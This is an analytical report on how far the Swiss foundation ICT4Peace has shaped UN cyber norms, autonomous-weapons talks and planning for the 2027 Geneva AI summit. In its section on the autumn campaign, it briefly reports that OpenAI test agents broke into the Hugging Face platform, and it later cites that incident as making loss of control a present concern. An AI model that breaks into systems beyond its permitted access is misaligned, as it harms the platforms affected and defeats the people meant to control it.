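The foundation's name appears in the preamble to UN Security Council Resolution 2395, adopted on 21 December 2017, where the Council recognises the "UN CTED-ICT4 Peace Tech Against Terrorism initiative". The resolution extended the mandate of CTED, the Council's counter-terrorism directorate, which assesses how well states meet their counter-terrorism obligations. The initiative brought technology companies, including small ones, together with governments, academics and civil society to disrupt terrorists' use of the internet while respecting human rights.

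This mention is stronger than any ICT4Peace can point to for its cyber proposals, and it confirms one of the two resolutions the foundation cites. The same words appear in the UN Security Council's *draft resolution* (2017), which had ten sponsors, including the United States, Britain and France. The draft has the same date as the resolution, so it can't be used to tell who suggested the sentence.

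Recognition in a preamble creates no obligations. The Council was dealing with terrorists' use of the internet, whereas the 11 norms concern the conduct of states. The mention shows that ICT4Peace had built a project with a UN body and that Council members thought the project worth naming, but it isn't evidence either way on whether the foundation shaped cyber norms.

### Getting into the room

ICT4Peace was able to join the talks because it has consultative status with ECOSOC, the UN's Economic and Social Council. The first OEWG turned away many NGOs and companies that lacked this accreditation. But even accredited groups had limited access. The OEWG's main exchange with non-governmental groups, in December 2019, was an informal meeting held separately from its official sessions and chaired by someone from outside the OEWG. The OEWG excluded non-governmental participants from its final session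 in March 2021, when states settled the text. A few governments held informal online consultations instead.

ICT4Peace lists 13 statements and submissions for the second OEWG, one of them joint. In February 2025 Buzatu told an informal meeting that the foundation could not afford to travel to New York for the following week's session. An organisation that cannot attend can still submit papers, but it misses the conversations in which delegates negotiate wording.

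The foundation therefore had a practical interest in the rules for the Global Mechanism. Eight organisations and six individual experts supported ICT4Peace's *Joint civil society statement at Chairʼs informal dialogue on July 3, 2025* (2025). They objected to draft rules that would let any single state veto an organisation that lacked ECOSOC accreditation. They preferred a plan from Canada and Chile, backed by 40 states, that allowed a majority vote as a last resort. They also wanted to speak under each agenda item, rather than in one session a week as the draft proposed, and to be able to speak remotely. ICT4Peace already had ECOSOC accreditation, so the veto did not threaten it, but remote speaking would have helped it directly. Meyer judged the rules that states eventually agreed on "far from ideal", though better for NGOs than earlier arrangements.

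States scheduled an organisational meeting of the Global Mechanism for March 2026. ICT4Peace's list of its UN cyber work begins with Meyer's analysis of the OEWG's final report and includes no submission to the new forum. The foundation may have a better chance of influencing individual governments. In November 2025 it and the Organization of American States ran a three-day workshop to help Mexico develop its position on international law in cyberspace. Mexico had already proposed regular reporting, and if it later argued for peer review, it would be taking up the foundation's proposal.

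### Eggenschwiler's nine cases

Eggenschwiler's thesis, one of the few independent studies of organisations like ICT4Peace, examines how non-state actors contribute to cyber norms and how effective they are. She collected more than 600 documents, observed international meetings between 2017 and 2019, and interviewed 32 practitioners and scholars. She rated each organisation on what it produced, whether governments and others changed their behaviour or positions in response, and whether cyberspace became safer or the wider body of norms grew stronger.

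Her nine cases fall into three groups:

- Civil society and academia: Global Partners Digital, the Hague Program for Cyber Norms, and the international lawyers who wrote the second edition of the Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations.
- Companies: Microsoft, Siemens and Kaspersky Lab.
- Expert communities: the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, FIRST, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

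Eggenschwiler found that, besides lobbying, these organisations explain technical and legal questions to officials, draft norms, train people, bring rivals together and prompt governments to state their legal views. Most scored highly for output, but their wider effects were much weaker, and harmful cyber operations did not decline. She adds that organisations build norms more easily when they have good access to governments and their ideas are close to the prevailing debate. ICT4Peace has had a fair amount of both, except on peer review, where its idea was far from what states would accept.

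ICT4Peace is not one of the nine. Eggenschwiler mentions it as a co-sponsor of the 2017 commentary and a partner of the Hague Program, and she cites several of its publications, including a 2014 paper by Camino Kavanagh and Stauffacher on civil society's role in cybersecurity, so she knew the foundation and found its research useful. In her introduction, she gives examples of initiatives that seven non-state organisations or groups launched after the cyber GGE failed in 2017. ICT4Peace is the only one of the seven that did not become a case study, if the Hague Program is counted as Leiden University.

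Eggenschwiler chose cases that were rich in information and varied in type. She did not rank the whole field, warned against generalising from her cases, and left less vocal organisations to later research. Her choice suggests that ICT4Peace was not an obvious first pick for a specialist in 2020, but it also means that her ratings cannot show whether the foundation was effective.

The thesis is more useful for showing what good evidence looks like. Dennis Broeders of the Hague Program proposed that states not interfere with the "public core" of the internet, meaning its main protocols and infrastructure. That distinctive phrase appeared in the Paris Call and in the reasoning around an EU cybersecurity law, and the Global Commission's final report names Broeders in a footnote as an early proponent. The Dutch government cited a specific rule of the Tallinn Manual when it set out its legal views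 to parliament. In its submissions, ICT4Peace points to no comparable footnote or citation for any of its cyber proposals.

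## Its positions on autonomous weapons and extreme AI risks, and who took them up

ICT4Peace mainly argued that the UN had defined the subject of autonomous weapons too narrowly. Diplomats in Geneva were discussing machines that kill in war, but similar software could also harm people in countries at peace. In 2026 the foundation turned to extreme AI risks, which it wants on the agenda of the AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva in June 2027.

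### Peace-time threats

Stauffacher wrote in ICT4Peace's *Geneva Talks on Autonomous Weapons* (October 2025) that the foundation had been active on LAWS since 2014. CCW states took up the subject that year. The earliest dated item in ICT4Peace's *Policy Briefs, Recorded Talks and OP-EDs on AI, Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2025) is a lecture from November 2017, but the list is only a selection, so there may have been earlier work. The evidence better supports a start in 2016, when ICT4Peace and partners in Zurich launched the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology, a forum for engineers, ethicists and lawyers.

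Regina Surber, an adviser to both the foundation and the hub, developed the argument about "peace-time threats". She set it out in *Artificial Intelligence* (Surber 2017), ten days after the LAWS expert group's first meeting. She began with two gaps in the talks. First, states were discussing physical machines, although armed forces also wanted autonomous software for attack and defence in computer networks. Second, states were considering only armed conflict, because the CCW rests on humanitarian law. Police could use the same weapons against crowds or hostage-takers, and human rights law, which applies in those cases, allows much less force.

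Surber then discussed software that isn't a weapon. Autonomous programs could produce disinformation on a mass scale. They could also identify likely criminals from faces and personal data, so an algorithm working from faulty data would separate suspects from innocent people. In a time of scarcity, an insurer's software could determine which patients received treatment. Surber also objected to saying that software "decides". She argued that it calculates, and that people who miss the difference may give up human decisions without noticing. Near the end, she reported that some experts think humanity should choose not to create an "invasive artificial species" of autonomous agents. Their concern is close to the loss of control that the foundation warns about today.

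A longer paper, Surber's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), was mainly about harm from non-weaponised technology. The same month, Surber's *Autonomous technology* (2018) made the argument in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a leading Swiss newspaper.

Much of this has proved sound, especially the warning about machine-made disinformation. But Surber mostly brought together other people's ideas, and she credited them. The point about policing came from the legal scholar Christof Heyns, who had put it to CCW states at an informal meeting. The points about rationing and artificial species drew on Dirk Helbing of ETH Zurich. The argument also covers too much for one negotiation, since a weapons treaty could restrict an armed police drone but is the wrong place for rules on health insurance.

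### What the ICRC asks for

The ICRC starts from the law of war and asks for something much narrower. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, an advocacy paper of June 2026, argues that people who use such weapons often won't know exactly what they will strike, or when and where. This makes it hard to protect civilians as the law requires, and it leaves life-and-death choices to a machine. The ICRC considers existing law insufficient and wants a new binding protocol to the CCW with two tiers:

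- States would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly.
- They would restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

The ICRC does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. Its precedent is the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, which states agreed before those weapons had spread. It also mentions human rights law, so its position overlaps with Surber's. But the ICRC confines itself to weapons and tells governments what to adopt and at which meeting, so a delegate can put its request into a draft. Surber wanted a wider debate across disciplines, which gives negotiators nothing specific to draft.

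States in the talks disagreed over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the description of the weapons. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it, while most others feared a loophole for weapons that only injure people or damage property. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, report that the group explored a clarification based on an ICRC suggestion. The clarification received wide support, including initial support from Israel and the United States. ICT4Peace lacks similar evidence from independent researchers that its own ideas on LAWS were the source of a proposal.

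### Inside and outside the expert group's mandate

The LAWS expert group had a mandate for 2024–2026 to formulate elements of an "instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. It worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair kept updating. The draft has five parts: a description of the weapons, the application of humanitarian law, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance with that law, and accountability. Disinformation, profiling and medical rationing don't fit naturally into any of them. Surber had already described the dangers of non-weaponised technology in 2018 as "beyond the scope of the CCW's mandate", so their absence from the draft doesn't show that negotiators considered and rejected her argument.

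In 2025 the group spent much of its time on "context-appropriate human control and judgment", the chair's compromise wording for what people must still do when a weapon selects its own targets. Most states accepted the phrase but disagreed about its legal force. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that humanitarian law already implies such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance that the law does not require. A new protocol would mostly spell out existing duties if Austria is right, but would create new ones if the United States is.

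The point about policing did come up, but in New York, where the General Assembly held informal consultations on autonomous weapons on 12 and 13 May 2025, with 96 states taking part. According to Bruun and colleagues, many participants welcomed the chance to discuss human rights and the use of these weapons outside armed conflict. That matches part of Surber's argument and loosely counts as uptake, but it is poor evidence of her influence because Heyns had made the same point to the same governments earlier and from a better position.

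ICT4Peace seems to have followed the expert group more than it tried to write the group's text. Its selected list contains reports on the group's 2018 and 2019 sessions, a panel talk at a 2019 side event, lectures and newspaper articles. It includes no working paper for the group and no submission to the UN Secretary-General's reports on LAWS or military AI. Other NGOs did make submissions. Reaching Critical Will's *2026 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* lists one on autonomous weapons from the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom among its resources.

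In his October 2025 article, written "with the help of ChatGPT", Stauffacher explains the state of the talks but proposes nothing and leaves out peace-time threats. He also gets two basic dates wrong. The chair introduced the rolling text in 2024, not 2021, and the group's mandate ran through 2026, not 2025. These errors are small, but someone closely involved in the talks would probably have caught them.

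The UN now holds separate discussions on military AI other than autonomous weapons. The first, an "informal exchange" under General Assembly resolution 80/58, took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that states and NGOs considered targeting software, AI that advises commanders, and the danger of AI in nuclear command. The United States stayed away, and Russia opposed any binding measure. Participants agreed on little except that more talks would be useful. Klare names none of the NGOs, so we can't tell from his article whether ICT4Peace took part. Most of the discussion concerned conventional military operations, and peace-time harms again received little attention.

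### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what should follow the expert group's mandate. By mid-week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. One proposal was to negotiate a protocol by 2028, but the consensus rule allowed any state to block it.

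*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. On Friday the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. In the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both elements, and by half past three both were gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

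Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result a setback. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Both views have some merit, but Løvold's is closer to what the treaty's supporters obtained. The old mandate covered only elements of an instrument, and states may now draft the instrument itself, but Russia and the United States can still stop it from becoming binding.

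The ICRC had asked states to launch negotiations on a protocol, and they didn't, even though it had a legal mandate, a precise request and a large majority on its side. A small foundation could hardly have done better, so the lack of visible uptake of ICT4Peace's ideas in these talks is only weak evidence about their quality.

### The Zurich roundtable

ICT4Peace has a more direct route to the people planning the Geneva AI summit. Switzerland follows Britain, South Korea, France and India as host of the series, and Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June 2027. On 1 April 2026 the foundation and GenAI Zürich, an AI conference, held an early planning roundtable. ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event* says they did so at the Swiss government's invitation. The claim is credible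 because two officials preparing the summit moderated the discussion with Stauffacher, namely Thomas Schneider of BAKOM, the federal communications office, and Markus Reubi, the foreign ministry's project lead.

GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combines the discussion with 52 substantive written responses. The organisers submitted it for a government consultation in Bern on 13 April. It recommends five priorities: trusted digital infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy and adoption, human rights and humanitarian questions, and help for smaller states. Military AI falls under human rights and humanitarian questions, where the paper suggests a workstream on humanitarian law and high-risk uses.

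Extreme AI risks are not among the five. Some participants wanted to move the debate away from "risk rhetoric alone" and towards resilience and usable methods. The organisers advised against turning the summit into "a universal treaty process". Stauffacher's campaign later that year for action on extreme risks therefore didn't come from the consultation he had helped to run.

The guest list may explain part of this. Most of the 42 participants came from Swiss universities, technology companies and business groups, including six from ETH Zurich. The list includes people from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business but no one from Diplo, UNIDIR, GCSP or the ICRC. A similar meeting in Geneva might have given more attention to weapons and catastrophic risks. The organisers caution that their report is not a representative survey.

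The roundtable asked for usable tools, wide participation and attention to human rights, which fits the government's plans well. According to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, Fabiola Gianotti, the summit's delegate and a former CERN director-general, will help shape its scientific standing and "practical focus". Albert Rösti, the Swiss environment minister, has called for AI governance that puts people at the centre.

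But this agreement is not evidence that the roundtable influenced the government. Schneider supplied the guiding questions, and one asked which concrete tools Swiss researchers and companies could present at the summit. Participants who answered with toolkits, test environments and open models were partly repeating the government's own idea. The report also mentions an ICT4Peace toolkit as an example of what Switzerland could offer, but this isn't outside recognition because ICT4Peace co-wrote the report. The roundtable did give the foundation early access to the summit's planners, which few NGOs of its size have.

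### The autumn campaign and the vote in Bern

ICT4Peace had called for Swiss AI rules long before the summit. In *ICT4Peace in Neue Zürcher Zeitung (NZZ) demands an urgent public debate*, Surber and Stauffacher (2018) wanted the authorities to prepare before the technology advanced further. Stauffacher wrote in the NZZ again on 14 September 2026, about the extreme risks of AI, arguing that "Switzerland's hour has come". Deutschlandfunk, the German public radio station, then interviewed him about regulating and slowing the most advanced models. He also wrote an article for *Le Temps*, a Geneva newspaper, with a headline meaning roughly that ambition can't be had at a discount. It opened with OpenAI test agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face over the summer.

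ICT4Peace's *Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) and UN GGE Geneva* includes a notice of 3 October headlined "Swiss Parliament backs minimum standards on extreme AI risks", which dates the decision to 2 October. The headline also calls for "matching ambition and resources". The decision looks like a success for ICT4Peace, though the notice does not credit the organisation with the vote or name a chamber or sponsor.

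"Parliament backs" could describe a vote on either a motion or a postulate. A motion normally binds the Swiss government only if both chambers of parliament adopt it, while a postulate, which asks the government to examine a question and report back, needs the support of only one. The official record would show which chamber voted, on what text and at whose request, and whether the sponsor mentioned ICT4Peace. Without that evidence, the foundation's notice supports only the claim that parliament moved in a direction the foundation welcomed.

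The order of events is only weak evidence that the NZZ article influenced the vote, which came 18 days later. The Swiss government normally gives a written opinion on a motion before a chamber votes on it, so the sponsor may well have submitted this one before the article appeared. Politicians had also read the news about Hugging Face, which could have prompted both the article and the vote.

Matching language would not show where the idea came from either, because "minimum standards" resembles the minimum safeguards in the Strategic Foresight Group's July report. If a member of parliament took the idea from that report, ICT4Peace may have helped to spread it but did not devise it.

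### Wuzhen

On 4 November Stauffacher gave a keynote at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China. ICT4Peace says he was invited by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the state internet regulator, and CICIR, a Chinese institute for international relations. It also says he had moderated an earlier panel on cyber norms in Wuzhen that CICIR organised.

The keynote, "Extreme AI Risks and the Road to Geneva 2027", came with a call for "a shared response". Stauffacher had set out his aims for the summit in a speech in Shenzhen in August, where he asked governments to bring several initiatives into "one architecture" in Geneva, according to ICT4Peace's abstract. They included the UN's Global Mechanism on ICT security, the proposed compact on extreme AI risks, and a World AI Cooperation Organization that President Xi Jinping was promoting. He also said that companies, scientists and civil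 society must help set the rules and that international law applies fully to AI.

In the Shenzhen text, ICT4Peace (2026) counts 29 states as founding members of Xi's organisation and describes Xi's principles without criticism. A Swiss speaker who gives that organisation a place in a Geneva plan is useful to his hosts, which may be one reason for the Wuzhen invitation. There is still a good case for going, because no agreement on extreme risks will work without China, and one respondent to the Zurich consultation argued that Swiss neutrality is credible only if it engages both the US and China. The proposal itself is weaker. Its "architecture" includes everyone's initiative, which avoids offending anyone but gives no government a specific duty to accept or refuse.

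### The case for a different summit

Diplo would emphasise different issues at the summit. Digital Watch's *Weekly newsletter* describes how debate has moved from "existential" risks in 2023 to "existing" ones, such as disinformation and damage to jobs and education, with growing concern that a few companies will monopolise AI. It recommends apprenticeships in which people learn to use AI by working with it under a mentor. Digital Watch's *How Switzerland can shape AI in 2026* reports that Diplo's Jovan Kurbalija wants retraining, support for regions in transition, and more control over sensitive data in fields such as health and elections.

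This description of the debate already looks dated, because since the Hugging Face break-in, loss of control has been a present concern that can't wait until existing problems are solved. The practical argument is stronger, because a two-day summit can produce training programmes and shared tools that smaller countries can use at once, whereas limits on the most advanced models depend on the United States and China. Participants in Zurich made the same point about military AI, and the CCW conference later showed how easily a major power can stop a text that most states want.

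The two agendas overlap more than their supporters suggest. Disinformation, one of the existing risks on Diplo's list, was the first peace-time threat that Surber described in 2017. Respondents to the Zurich consultation proposed common formats for reporting AI incidents, tests that try to make models misbehave, and shared evaluation benchmarks. A hospital or a small ministry could use these to check the systems it buys, and the July report calls for incident reporting and safety tests as protection against catastrophe. These measures are modest enough for a summit to adopt without a treaty, so they are a more realistic goal for ICT4Peace than a single global architecture.
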